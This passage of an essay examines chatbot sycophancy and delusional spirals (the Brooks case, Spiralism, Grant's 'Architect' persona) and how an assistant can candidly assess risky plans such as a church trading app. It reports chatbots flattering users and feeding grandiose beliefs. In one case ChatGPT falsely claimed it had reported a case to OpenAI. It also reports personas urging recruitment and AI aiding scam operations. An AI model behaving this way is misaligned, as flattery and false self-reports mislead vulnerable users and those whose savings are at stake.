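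Brooks is harder to classify. Moore and colleagues quote the standard psychiatric definition of delusions as fixed beliefs that conflicting evidence doesn't change. Brooks held his belief for less than three weeks and gave it up within about an hour of getting a plain answer. He might have been closer to a sincere optimist than his behaviour suggested, in which case an honest reply on the first evening could have spared him the rest of the episode. Or he may have been ready to accept such a reply only after so many experts had ignored him.

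Isolation explains little in his case. He had three children, at least four close friends, colleagues and a brother who visited, and he withdrew from them as the spiral went on. Moore and colleagues suggest that long hours with a chatbot may themselves be a form of isolation. If so, isolation is partly a result of the spiral, and finding lonely people among the victims in a survey would not show that loneliness came first.

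Drugs plausibly contribute in some cases. Brooks smoked cannabis compulsively towards the end, and ChatGPT guided him through meditation sessions that involved it. Milton places this around the eighteenth day, after Brooks had written to the security agencies and begun to fear surveillance. The cannabis may have made him worse, but on this timeline it didn't start the belief.

The last possibility is that these people would have launched something anyway. Brooks had long felt capable of more, and he joked with friends about striking it rich. But he had used ChatGPT for years without claiming a discovery, and the chatbot suggested the patent, the licensing and the warnings to governments. Without it, he would very likely have watched a video about pi and taken the idea no further. Alary already had a product in mind, so he might have spent money on it regardless, although the unified theory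 of physics seems to have come from the chats. A chatbot's influence is easiest to see when the user brought only a question. The lay leader would bring a finished plan and a calling from God, so it would be much harder to tell what the chatbot's praise had added.

All of these people used models from 2024 and 2025. Milton reports that OpenAI says it has since reduced inadequate responses to users in distress by 65% to 80%. Moore and colleagues still found sycophancy and delusional content in the GPT-5 chats, but they had too little data to say whether GPT-5 was better or worse than GPT-4o.

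### Whether a community has lost money

As far as the reporting shows, none of these people took money from a congregation or any other community. Biesma and Alary spent heavily on their own projects, and Brooks gave up his job to work for the support group. Their families suffered too. Millar's wife left him, and Brooks's youngest son told him tearfully, "I hate pi." These cases support the claim that a chatbot can help make someone far too confident and less responsive to other people, but they provide no example of the final step, in which that confidence costs a community its savings.

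Timing may partly explain the gap. NovaTechFX and the Regalados were already taking investors' money when ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022. The civil judgment against the Regalados came more than three and a half years after they started selling. At that pace, a court might not rule until late 2028 on a scheme that a chatbot encouraged in the spring of 2025. Investigators would also need the chat logs, because a defendant has an obvious motive to blame a chatbot for his optimism and the logs would be the best way to check.

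But a more lasting reason may be that the cases that reach journalists and psychiatrists involve people in visible trouble. Brooks wrote to dozens of strangers about codes and aliens, and almost nobody answered. A man who is barely sleeping and thinks agents are watching his house would struggle to raise money, and his friends are more likely to worry about him than to invest. A lay leader with an ordinary-sounding trading app, a good reputation and a calm manner would be far better at collecting money, and no one would think to send him to a doctor or ask to see what his chatbot had told him.

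## How chatbots help a belief or a leader gain followers

A private belief is more likely to gain followers than Allan Brooks's was if other people's chatbots are producing the same belief, or if the believer already has an audience. Spiralism, a loose set of mystical ideas about AI, had no leader but spread in 2025 among people whose chatbots had all begun to talk in much the same way. That same year, Robert Edward Grant, an author with a large New Age following, gave his followers a chatbot loaded with his work.

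### Spiralism

For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), the researcher Adele Lopez searched by hand through hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. She found people posting on behalf of chatbot characters that claimed to be conscious and kept returning to the same images. She called these characters "spiral personas". Their users share a vocabulary:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
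| The Spiral | A cycle or force that supposedly underlies consciousness and unites AIs |
| Recursion | Roughly the same idea |
| The Flame | An AI's awareness of itself |
| Flamebearer | A title for the human partner |
| Dyad | A user and a persona who post together |
| Seed | A short prompt that people copy to produce a similar persona in another chat |
| Spore | A file that defines one particular persona, so that a user can bring it back |

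In a typical case, a user came to believe in April 2025 that a chatbot had "awakened", and in May introduced it on several Reddit forums with a long manifesto the chatbot had written. By June the two had a project, such as a website, a chat server or a set of seeds to hand out. By July the chatbot was writing almost everything the account posted. Lopez warns that the timing varied a lot and that she put the stages in this order partly to tell the story.

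The chatbots encouraged users to recruit. According to AInauten's summary of a 2026 report by The Verge, one Reddit post called on readers to spread knowledge of the Spiral through books, scientific papers, social media, videos and music, and complained that people refused to believe. But only about 30% of the personas tracked by CivAI, a group that published a version of Lopez's research, went on to organise some kind of project, according to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026).

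People disagree about why users recruit for chatbots. A reader replied to Lopez that people who believe an AI is conscious and trapped will naturally try to help it. The reader considered this misguided altruism and saw no need to compare it with parasites. Lopez agreed that altruism was part of the motive, but thought that much of the motive was "the inflated self-importance the AI seeded and reinforced in them". If she is right, flattery made these users confident and also gave them a reason to look for converts. But she was judging from public posts, which might read much the same whether the user felt important or felt sorry for the AI.

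### How many people it reached

TechRepublic reports that Lopez estimated there were about 10,000 cases across Reddit, Discord and three other platforms at one point in 2025. The figure is uncertain because counting accounts misses people who never posted about their chatbot and can count people twice if they posted in two places. Even if it is right, it is only about one case for every 80,000 of the 800 million people who were using ChatGPT each week that October.

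Discussing The Verge's report in *A Religion With No Church*, Brinsa (2026) notes that many of these accounts drew little or no response. Moderators of ordinary Reddit forums quickly removed the posts, which often led users to set up their own forums. Many of the manifestos were explicitly meant for the training data of future AI models, so a lack of human readers may not have discouraged their writers.

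A movement can have thousands of members and still be bad at recruiting. Suppose 1,000 people a month come to believe in the Spiral through their own chats, and every ten believers recruit three more. The 1,000 recruit 300, who recruit 90, and so on, for a total of about 1,430, less than a third of whom were recruited by other believers. If the chatbot stopped producing believers directly, each new round of recruits would be less than a third the size of the last, and the movement would soon stop growing.

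Lopez found that GPT-4o started the vast majority of cases, though users often carried their personas over to other models. TechRepublic reports that posts about spiralism fell sharply after OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, which is roughly what one would expect if most converts had come to spiralism through that model.

But other causes probably contributed. OpenAI had also retired GPT-4o in August 2025 and restored it within days after users protested. Lopez noticed posts declining that month even though the model came back, so some people may have lost interest. Others may have kept their beliefs but lost the persona that wrote their posts. About half of the accounts Lopez originally recorded were still active and devoted to the subject in 2026.

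### Whether people wrote the pattern themselves

Sceptics can explain why thousands of chatbots talk about spirals without assuming that the AI has beliefs and wants to spread them. In their account, people wrote prompts asking for a wise, mystical character and shared only the ones that worked. As this was repeated, the prompts would get better at producing the character, much as a chain letter improves with copying.

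Some of Lopez's own evidence supports them. In the few transcripts she found, the user had often started with a seed. When she tried several seeds on ChatGPT 5, about half produced the right sort of persona. She also accepts that users often set out to produce an awakening and then want to show it off. Lopez considered whether the personas act deliberately, but thought they most likely spread mainly as parasites do, without malice. Raymond Douglas, in *Persona Parasitology*, notes that the parasite comparison has so far been mainly descriptive and asks what it predicts.

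Prompts probably aren't the whole explanation, though. The Verge traced spiralism largely to long, personal conversations in which users asked chatbots about their identity or consciousness. TechRepublic cites research by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, in which emotional disclosures and philosophical talk about a model's identity moved several models away from their usual assistant character. Conversations about coding or writing moved them far less. So a user who asks a chatbot who it really is may get a mystical answer without copying a prompt.

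Lopez also got spiralist behaviour from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024. Spiralist posts barely existed before 2025, so the model can't have learned the behaviour from them, though it could have learned it from older writing about mysticism and consciousness. Her other evidence that the themes arose separately is weaker. Some users were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts, but two people who had used copies of the same seed would be just as upset.

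The timing also suggests that the model played a part. Cases surged at the start of April 2025, about three weeks before the flattering update that OpenAI later withdrew, so that update can't have started the surge. Lopez suspects an earlier update, from March 27. But a popular seed that began to circulate that week could have produced the same surge.

In *From chatbots to astral intelligences*, Treasure (2025) attributes spiritual beliefs about AI partly to how chatbots behave and partly to the human tendency to detect minds. Treasure describes believers who showed no sign of paranoia or delusion, and Lopez likewise found that psychosis was the exception.

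How to prevent such cases depends on which explanation is right. If seeds are the main cause, a developer could train a model to decline the role they describe. If long conversations about identity are enough, the model has to stay steady even fifty messages into a conversation with a user who has never heard of the Spiral. A developer could find out which matters more by running the same long conversation with and without a seed and counting how often the familiar images appear.

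### The Architect

Grant already had an audience when he acquired his chatbot. He presents a show on Gaia, a streaming service for spiritual programmes. When he spoke to Evans in *Sir Robert Edward Grant and The Architect* (2025), he had about 750,000 followers on Instagram and 175,000 on YouTube.

In May 2025 Grant was leading a tour of the Egyptian pyramids. He says he felt an electric shock while praying with the group inside the pyramid of Khafre, and couldn't sleep that night. He began uploading ten years of his mathematical work to ChatGPT, which he had named the Architect and had been using for a book. By his account, it then told him that it was the first AI to achieve "mirror sentience". It estimated that this was worth $20 trillion to $50 trillion to the world.

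The next day Grant introduced the chatbot to the 50 people on the tour. It claimed to know past lives and future destinies. It later told Grant that he had prepared for this 13,000 years ago in Atlantis and had been a high priest in an even older civilisation. Grant told Evans that he was shocked by these claims, and that he had not programmed the chatbot to offer people sacred numbers or symbols. He shared a code that let his followers talk to it themselves.

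It is unclear how many did so. Evans reports a figure in the millions but attributes it to the Architect, and a chatbot's statements about itself are poor evidence. ChatGPT, for example, told Brooks that it had reported his case to OpenAI, which it had no way to do. A podcast on which Grant and the Architect answered questions together drew 50,000 views in a day. One commenter described talking to the Architect for three hours and feeling more deeply seen than by any human. Another called it "a chatGPT cult".

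Grant told Evans that the chatbot was "just a tool", helpful but not necessary for spiritual progress, and that he was not currently interested in profiting from it. Evans came away thinking that Grant sincerely believed he had awakened a new form of consciousness.

In *Spiralware*, the psychiatrist Tom Pollak describes how the product moved from a free version on ChatGPT to Grant's own platform, Orion Messenger, and then to Gaia, where it is now a paid feature called Architect+. In May 2026 Grant led a paid pilgrimage to Stonehenge and other British sites. Pollak says someone at these gatherings usually holds up a phone so that the group can consult the chatbot.

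None of this establishes that Grant committed fraud, and neither Evans nor Pollak reports any finding of fraud against him. His sale of subscriptions in 2026 also does not prove that he misled Evans in 2025, when he described only his interests at the time.

Gaia publishes one usage figure, for its wider AI Guide. Its management told investors that a test version had generated more than two million prompts early on. If each user sent 40 prompts, that would be 50,000 people. The figure doesn't show how many of them used Grant's chatbot or did anything it suggested.

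### What a chatbot can do for a leader

A leader has time to talk to only so many people. Lisa Braun Dubbels, a publicist for spiritual teachers quoted by Religion News Service, says wellness personalities have long relied on "models that require ongoing human presence", such as tours and retreats. A lay leader who gave each of his forty followers half an hour a day would be talking for 20 hours. A chatbot trained on his sermons could talk to all forty at once, at any hour.

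The chatbot is always available to followers, one of whom talked to the Architect for three hours. It is conjecture that this availability makes followers more loyal to the leader. Ibrahim and colleagues linked feeling understood by a flattering assistant to wanting its advice on personal problems, but their assistant did not represent a guru. A follower might equally become attached to the chatbot and stop attending the leader's events.

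Companies already sell answers in a leader's voice. According to Pollak, the wellness author Deepak Chopra's chatbot holds live conversations in his voice. Another chatbot draws on talks by the guru Nithyananda, which its makers say total more than 200,000 hours. Pollak describes Nithyananda as a fugitive from Indian law enforcement. A chatbot could therefore help a teacher stay present to followers he can't meet, though nobody has shown that they obey it as they would obey him.

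The most useful thing a chatbot can offer a leader may be agreement that looks independent. Grant and the Architect appeared side by side, and the Architect vouched for Grant's ancient importance. Suppose a follower thinks there is a 10% chance that the lay leader is a true prophet, and then the leader's chatbot says he is. If she believes it would confirm 99% of true prophets and only 10% of false ones, Bayes' rule raises her estimate to 52%. But a chatbot built on the leader's own sermons might confirm 99% of true prophets and 95% of false ones, in which case her estimate should rise only to 10.4%.

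Dorothy Martin made a similar mistake when she took an undercover researcher's invented dream as confirmation of the flood she had predicted. In Grant's case, the vouching is documented, but we don't know how much it influenced his followers, since many of them presumably believed in him already.

Some of these products also come with a reason to disregard disappointing answers. Grant told Evans that the Architect reflects the consciousness of the person using it, so someone who is not spiritually awakened gets an ordinary ChatGPT reply. By that reasoning, a dull answer is always the user's fault. The makers of Starseed Oracle, another chatbot in Pollak's survey, went further and presented contradictory answers to the same question as proof that it was working correctly. Spiritual content doesn't require such claims. The website of Ask The Goddess, which lets users consult 72 mythological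 figures, states that its answers are symbolic and predict nothing.

Grant's theory also gives him a special place. At his public event, he put fans' questions to the Architect because it was supposed to respond best to him. In spiralism, each user's chatbot tells them they have a special role, which may produce eager missionaries but few people willing to follow anyone else. This could help explain why spiralism never acquired a leader, though no one has tested the idea.

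A leader who controlled the software could read members' private conversations with it. Pollak describes an astrology product called Spiritual Origin that already offers healers a portal with session notes and shared "spiritual profiles" of their clients. Neither Pollak nor Evans suggests that Grant reads his followers' conversations.

### Whether these are cults

Journalists have been quick to use the word "cult", as in The Week's headline *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into*. Strange beliefs do not make a high-control group, so any comparison to a cult has to rest on how the group behaves.

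| Conduct | Spiralism | The Architect |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Users' other interests faded from their accounts, but no leader forbade them to see anyone | Followers meet in groups, and neither Evans nor Pollak reports orders to avoid relatives |
| Money | Seeds circulate free, though someone sold an "AI Bonding Spellbook" on Etsy | Gaia charges for access, and Grant's tours cost money |
| Cost of leaving | A user can stop posting, but may grieve for the persona | A follower can cancel, and neither writer reports threats or penalties |

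On this evidence, neither is a high-control group like NXIVM. Lopez found that people most often gave up a spiral persona after one of its lies was too blatant to accept, and no one could punish them for leaving. But losing a chatbot can still hurt people who are emotionally attached to it. When GPT-4o first disappeared in August 2025, many users mourned it as they would a friend or lover.

Such attachment can last without any group to enforce it. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes people still campaigning in October 2026 to save GPT-4o, eight months after its retirement. One had proposed that OpenAI release the trained model for others to run. The campaign is separate from spiralism, and wanting a favourite product back is not a sign of being in a cult. But it does show that OpenAI held a power no spiralist had, since it could take the model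 away from all of them at once.

The evidence on conduct is limited because most of it comes from public posts, product pages and interviews with a leader. A chatbot could be urging members to distrust their families in chats that no outsider sees. Pollak, who is studying how people use AI for spiritual purposes, writes that nobody yet has a systematic picture of that use.

A leader's chatbot is easier to test than the leader. An investigator can open an account, pose as a member with doubts, and ask whether to visit a sceptical sister and whether to put savings into the leader's latest project. If the chatbot repeatedly tells the investigator to stay away from the sister and hand over the money, that is direct evidence of the advice members receive.

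## How an assistant should assess a grand plan

The lay leader wants to know whether his plan for a trading app is any good before he has a chatbot of his own or any of his members' money. An honest answer is easiest to act on at this point, because he can still drop the plan without breaking a promise to anyone and hasn't yet told the congregation that God will make it work.

A candour norm is a rule that an assistant should state its real assessment of a plan, including the unwelcome parts, while still helping. A model could technically follow this rule by praising a plan for eight paragraphs and mentioning a risk in the ninth, so a designer needs to specify what the assessment must contain.

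### A candid answer, step by step

1. Restate the claim. The lay leader writes about a calling, his neighbours and an app. What he is claiming is that the app will earn members more than an ordinary fund would, at a risk they can afford. Putting it this way lets him correct a misunderstanding and leaves his calling out of the argument.
2. Name the assumption most likely to fail. He could fix a missing licence by bringing in a licensed broker, but nothing rescues the plan if the app can't beat an ordinary fund. He will find one clearly stated weakness harder to skip than a list of twelve risks.
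3. Give a base rate, meaning how often similar attempts succeed. Nobody keeps figures on trading apps launched in churches, so the assistant has to use a looser comparison and admit that it is loose. Most professional fund managers do worse than an index fund over ten years or more, for example. If it knows of no useful figures, it should admit that too and not make one up.
4. Propose a cheap test and a stopping rule. The cheapest test is a call to the state securities regulator to ask whether he needs a licence, which could end the plan in its present form within a day.
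5. Ask who else has seen the plan and what they objected to. If he has shown it only to friends who love it, the assistant can suggest his wife and a securities lawyer.
6. Say whose money is at risk. Here it is the savings of people who trust him, some of whom may be retired.

Testing the app itself may take longer than he expects. Suppose he runs it for 26 weeks with pretend money and compares its weekly returns with an index fund's. An app with no skill will beat the fund in about half the weeks. If he agrees to take no deposits unless the app beats the fund in at least 18 of those weeks, an app with no skill has only a 4% chance of passing.

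However, a good app that beats the fund in 60% of weeks would pass only 23% of the time. The stopping rule should therefore determine only when he may take other people's money. If the app fails, he can keep working on it and plan a longer trial without endangering anyone's savings.

The rule also has to limit the number of attempts. If he starts again after every failure, a useless app has about an 18% chance of passing at least once in five tries. If an AI coding tool writes 20 useless versions and he tests them all together, the chance that at least one passes is about 54%, assuming independent results. He also needs a limit on losses, because an app could win 18 weeks by a little and lose everything in the next.

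He should write the rule down before the test starts and give a copy to someone who will hold him to it, such as the church treasurer. The Canadian inventors who ignored advice to quit show how hard it is to stop after spending money.

### Three replies to the same message

A flattering assistant might call the app a powerful vision that unites faith and finance, then offer to help name it. A fact-checker would find nothing false in that reply. The lay leader's natural next step would be to announce the app on Sunday.

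A dismissive assistant might tell him that people without financial training lose money trading and that he should drop the idea. If he listened, the members' savings would be safe. But the reply gives him nothing to check and no way to show it is wrong, so he may take the plan to a friend who admires him, or reword the question until he gets a more favorable answer.

A candid reply could read:

> As I understand it, you expect this app to earn your members more than an ordinary index fund would. I think that is the part most likely to fail. Most professional managers don't beat index funds over ten years, and nothing you've described so far explains why the app would. You may also need a licence to invest other people's money, so I suggest calling the state securities regulator before you do anything else. If the plan still looks possible after that, I'd suggest running the app for six months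 with pretend money, and writing down now what result would make you stop. I urge you not to take deposits in the meantime, because some of the people you'd ask may depend on those savings, and they would bear the loss. Has your wife seen this, or anyone who knows securities law? What did they object to? I can help you write your questions for the regulator or set up the test.

His next step might now be a phone call. He could still ignore the advice, and no trial has compared replies like these on real founders. But this reply is the only one of the three that gives him something to do besides raise money or give up.

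The religious setting makes it harder for a model to be candid. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic reported sycophantic behaviour in 38% of guidance conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. But an assistant can assess the app without endorsing or disputing the lay leader's revelation.

### Matching the stakes and holding steady

The assistant should be blunter when more is at stake.

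| What he could lose | How the answer should change |
|---|---|
| A few of his own evenings | One sentence about the weak point, after the help he asked for |
| $20,000 of his own savings | The weak point comes first, with a test he can run before spending more |
| The members' savings | The weak point and the people who would bear the loss come first, and come up again whenever he asks for help that would bring in deposits |

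The assessment should stay the same in every row, since the app is no more likely to work when he risks only his own money. The assistant should change only how early and how plainly it mentions the weakness.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a version since replaced, similarly tied expressions of uncertainty to the stakes, calling for more explicit caution where a wrong answer could cause serious financial or physical harm. It also told the assistant not to put percentages on its own uncertainty unless someone asked. A base rate wouldn't break that rule, because it describes what happened to other people's ventures.

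When the lay leader objects, the assistant should assess how much his reply bears on whether the app works. Suppose the assistant starts with a 5% probability that the app really beats the fund in 60% of weeks and a 95% probability that the app has no skill, and that his friends would praise 95% of good plans and 90% of bad ones.

| What he comes back with | Chance that the app is good |
|---|---|
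| "You're being negative" | 5% |
| "My friends love it" | 5.3% |
| The app failed the 26-week test | 4% |
| The app passed the 26-week test | 24% |

After a pass, an assistant would be stubborn to keep its estimate at 5%, but it would be flattering him if it raised the estimate to 90%. The app would still probably be useless, so the members' savings should stay where they are.

### Telling grand from grandiose

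A model that rejected every claim that sounds too big would avoid a lot of flattery, but it would sometimes be badly wrong. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed the result by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

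Allan Brooks also believed that he and a chatbot had made a historic discovery in mathematics. An assistant that judged the two claims by how grand they were would have treated them alike. Judging by the claimants' credentials would have distinguished them, but it would also count against an outsider who was right.

When true claims are rare, it works badly for an assistant to judge them by how convincing they sound. Suppose 1,000 people tell an assistant that they have proved a famous theorem, and five of them have. If its impressions are right 95% of the time, it will accept about five correct proofs and 50 wrong ones. A proof checker avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on impressions. The assistant can tell all 1,000 people how to get their proofs checked.

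Other claims need other checks, and each check has to match what the person is claiming.

| Claim | A useful check | What proves little |
|---|---|---|
| "I've proved a famous theorem" | A proof checker accepts it, and a mathematician confirms that it states the right theorem | A chatbot finds the argument brilliant |
| "I can break modern encryption" | He decrypts a message that a stranger encrypted | He decrypts his own message |
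| "People want my product" | Strangers pay full price for it | Friends promise to buy it |
| "My app beats the market" | Months of dated trades, in statements sent directly by the broker | It would have made money on past prices |

The expert who sent Brooks puzzles to solve offered him this kind of check. Paying customers are good evidence that people want a product but no evidence that an investment works. NovaTechFX, for example, had more than 200,000 paying investors.

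The same ambition can be reasonable in one person and grandiose in another, depending on the evidence each has. An assistant can often learn more from how the person responds to a proposed test than from the claim itself. Someone with a grand but reasonable idea will usually want to know what result would count for or against it. It is a bad sign if the person explains in advance why a failed test wouldn't matter, or treats each failure as proof that powerful people are against them.

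Sometimes the assistant should set the business assessment aside. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec gives the example of a user who feels incredible after two nights without sleep and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland to "connect the final dots". In the approved reply, the assistant mentions the lack of sleep, suggests rest, and encourages the user to talk to a professional or someone they trust, whereas in the unacceptable one it celebrates the user's energy and lists flights. If the lay leader wrote that he hadn't slept since God showed him the app, his health would be a more urgent concern than index funds.

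### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

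The model should approach questions objectively by default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A user can ask it to take a particular perspective, but it shouldn't infer that preference from what it thinks the user wants to hear. The lay leader could therefore get the best case for his app by asking for it, but his excitement alone would not count as a request.

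Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI on how far a model should go in protecting people from their own choices. OpenAI criticises both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what a person "really" wants. OpenAI says the model should instead raise what the user may have overlooked and might later regret, such as the consequences of sending an angry email, and then leave the decision to the user.

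Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The trading app is a difficult case because respecting the founder's choice conflicts with protecting his members, who aren't part of the conversation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI is inviting the public to say where they disagree with the Spec's balance.

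In the 2025 version of its Spec, OpenAI wanted an assistant critiquing someone's work to be a firm sounding board, not "a sponge that doles out praise". OpenAI also ruled out white lies and treated deliberately withholding important information as a form of lying. A reply that knowingly left out the licence problem would have broken this rule even if every sentence in it was true. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice.

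The 2025 rules against lying and sycophancy were user-level defaults, which users could override with an explicit instruction. According to Mowshowitz, user-level principles still work that way. So a user who is tired of criticism can ask for encouragement, and a model that follows the Spec will usually provide it.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is stricter about white lies. It says Claude should avoid them altogether and be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. It is easier to test whether a model follows a rule, but a model with good character may respond better to a plan that no rule covers. To compare the two approaches, a tester would need to see how each company's models answer people like the lay leader.

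Models don't always follow the norms their developers publish. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own specifications, and found consistency gaps of up to 20%. In one example, GPT-4.1 made unrealistic guarantees to a user, despite a rule to be "rationally optimistic", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave balanced encouragement. Those models are old now, but OpenAI acknowledges that its current ones don't yet fully reflect the new Spec either.

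### The attorneys general's warning

US states have put pressure on AI developers. On December 9, 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, about sycophantic and delusional chatbot outputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *42 Attorneys General sent letter to artificial intelligence companies*. The signatories came from 38 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories.

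The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists some of what the attorneys general wanted from AI companies, including safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings to consumers. They asked the companies to commit to changes by January 16, 2026. Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs in face of Trump EO* reports that they threatened companies without adequate safeguards with civil and criminal prosecution.

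In their letter, which created no new law, the attorneys general argued that existing state laws already apply because sycophantic outputs can be "dark patterns", or designs that manipulate users. Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) explains that they also cited duties to warn users of risks and to avoid marketing defective products. Brooks's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on similar duties.

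The cases Pennsylvania highlighted involved suicides, a murder and other deaths, several involving children or elderly people. None concerned lost savings. A founder who lost his own money after a chatbot praised his plan could try the same legal arguments. Community members who gave him money would have a harder case, since they never used the chatbot and he decided what to tell them.

### What reduces flattery

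The simplest remedy is an instruction to the model. Naveed and Fain created an "objective" chatbot by telling GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy first and keep its position unless the user gave new evidence or a valid reason. The table compares this chatbot with the ordinary version.

| Measure | Ordinary version | Accuracy-first version |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the user's framing | 50.5% | 20.3% |
| Gave warmer feedback when users said they really liked the work | 94.7% | 65.2% |
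| Gave warmer feedback when users said they wrote it | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| Answered general-knowledge questions correctly | 54.3% | 53.0% |
| Users' satisfaction, out of 5 | 4.41 | 3.76 |
| Users' trust, out of 5 | 4.26 | 3.73 |

In the two feedback rows, 50% would mean that the user's remark made no difference. The instruction removed about half of the model's favouritism towards a user's own work and two-thirds of the effect of the user saying they liked a piece of work. The model's general knowledge barely changed. The first row may matter most for the lay leader, because a model that accepts his framing will help him launch the app without asking whether he should.

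The improvement came with lower user satisfaction and trust. In the policy discussions, people who used the accuracy-first version lost confidence in their opinion 13.9% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary version. A founder with a bad plan needs to lose some confidence, but he probably won't rate the assistant highly for it.

Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked being contradicted or only the way the assistant did it, because their instructions changed both. If the delivery is to blame, a kinder tone could recover most of the approval. The FIGS results give some reason for optimism, since GPT-6-Astra had one of the lowest rates of both flattery and coldness.

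The UK AI Security Institute tested a remedy for sycophancy in which the model first turns the user's statement into a question and then answers the question. "My app will beat the market" becomes "Will this app beat the market?" This reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and it is easy to add to an existing assistant. Rephrasing can't supply facts that the founder left out, so the assistant would still have to ask who has seen the plan and whose money the founder wants to use.

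A developer could also change what training rewards. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose rewarding later outcomes, such as less regret and steady progress towards a person's goals, instead of approval at the end of a reply. They acknowledge the main difficulty: approval arrives at once, while those outcomes are delayed, scarce and hard to trace to any one conversation. INDXcoin's buyers, for example, waited years for a court ruling on what they had been sold, which is far too long for a training signal.

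Evidence on training changes that have been tested is less encouraging. In the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, reversing the grading rules lowered a small model's wrongful agreement by only three percentage points. The experiment tested one set of rules on one model, so a better-designed reward might achieve much more.

Anderson and colleagues also want developers to let users choose a role for the assistant. A "concierge" does what the user asks, a "collaborator" helps think the problem through, and a "coach" challenges the user. The coach would have to explain its objections, and the user could overrule it. This would suit a founder who already wants criticism, but the founder who most needs a coach may well pick the concierge. An assistant should therefore probably act as a coach by default once other people's savings are involved.

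### When candour does harm

An assistant's candid criticism will sometimes stop a good plan. A human adviser's criticism will too, but different advisers make different mistakes. If 100 founders with good plans each ask a different adviser, and each adviser wrongly rejects 30% of good plans, about 70 of the founders will get a favourable answer. If all 100 ask the same assistant and it misinterprets a licensing rule that affects them all, it could discourage all of them.

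An assistant can limit this damage by telling founders where to check its main objection and what evidence would change its assessment. The lay leader can correct a mistake about licences with one phone call to the regulator. The office cleaner can check a warning about her prices against her own hours and costs, so if the assistant has the figures wrong, she can find out in an evening and keep her business.

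Harshness can also drive people away. Anderson and colleagues cite research on reactance, the tendency to resist advice that feels like a threat to one's freedom. A founder who feels lectured may stop asking or may find a more agreeable assistant within minutes, and then the candid assistant has protected nobody.

There is little evidence so far that polite disagreement makes people leave mid-conversation. Naveed and Fain's participants averaged 3.57 exchanges (a message and its reply) per discussion with the accuracy-first version and 3.38 with the ordinary one, not a significant difference. But they were paid to take part and had no ambitions of their own at stake. A developer would learn more by measuring how many real founders return after a critical first reply, and whether their plans have improved when they do.

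The most principled objection is that people have a right to take risks. OpenAI writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it doesn't want models to obey or ignore instructions based on its own view of what is good for society, because "we value human autonomy and intellectual freedom". If the lay leader wants to risk $20,000 of his own money on the app after hearing that it will probably fail, an assistant that kept nagging him or quietly gave him worse help would be overstepping.

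Candour fits well with that right, since he can't choose a risk that nobody has told him about. But if the assistant exaggerates the danger to get its way, it is manipulating him, so its estimate should not rise or fall with the stakes. He may also reasonably ask for encouragement on a hard day, and the assistant can praise his effort without changing its view of the app.

The members have the same right to decide about their own savings, but they can use it only if someone tells them the app will probably fail. A designer could therefore let the lay leader switch off warnings about his own money but not about theirs. If he then asks for an announcement that omits the risk, the assistant has to decide what to refuse as well as what to say.

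## When an assistant should refuse to help raise money or recruit

A refusal norm names the help an assistant should withhold, such as writing a false promise of returns. Professional swindlers show which kinds of help it should cover. A lay leader who asks for an announcement that leaves out the risk wants what a swindler wants, a text that gets people to hand over money they would otherwise keep.

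### What swindlers gain from AI

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network of ChatGPT accounts that very likely operated from Cambodia. Its users ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams, often in combination. They used ChatGPT to translate messages, keep up fake dating profiles and invent investment experts. They also made images of forged documents and a fake trading screen. Some messages promised "risk-free" investments or told targets to keep the conversation secret. The scammers' own chats suggest they reached hundreds of people and that some lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not verify the losses.

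These users needed no encouragement, but AI supplied labour, and scams take a lot of it. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds an intimate friendship online before proposing a fake investment. They interviewed 145 insiders and found that in one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did the chatting that comes before any money moves. They also had 22 volunteers text two partners for a week without knowing that one was an AI. The volunteers did what the AI asked 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human. The trial was small, but it suggests that a model can do this work well.

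An organiser within a congregation already has the trust that those scammers spend weeks building, so AI is more useful to him for writing a brochure, a monthly statement and answers to worried members. Without AI, he might have asked a bookkeeper or a copywriter to write these, and either could have refused.

### Who obeys an order to cheat

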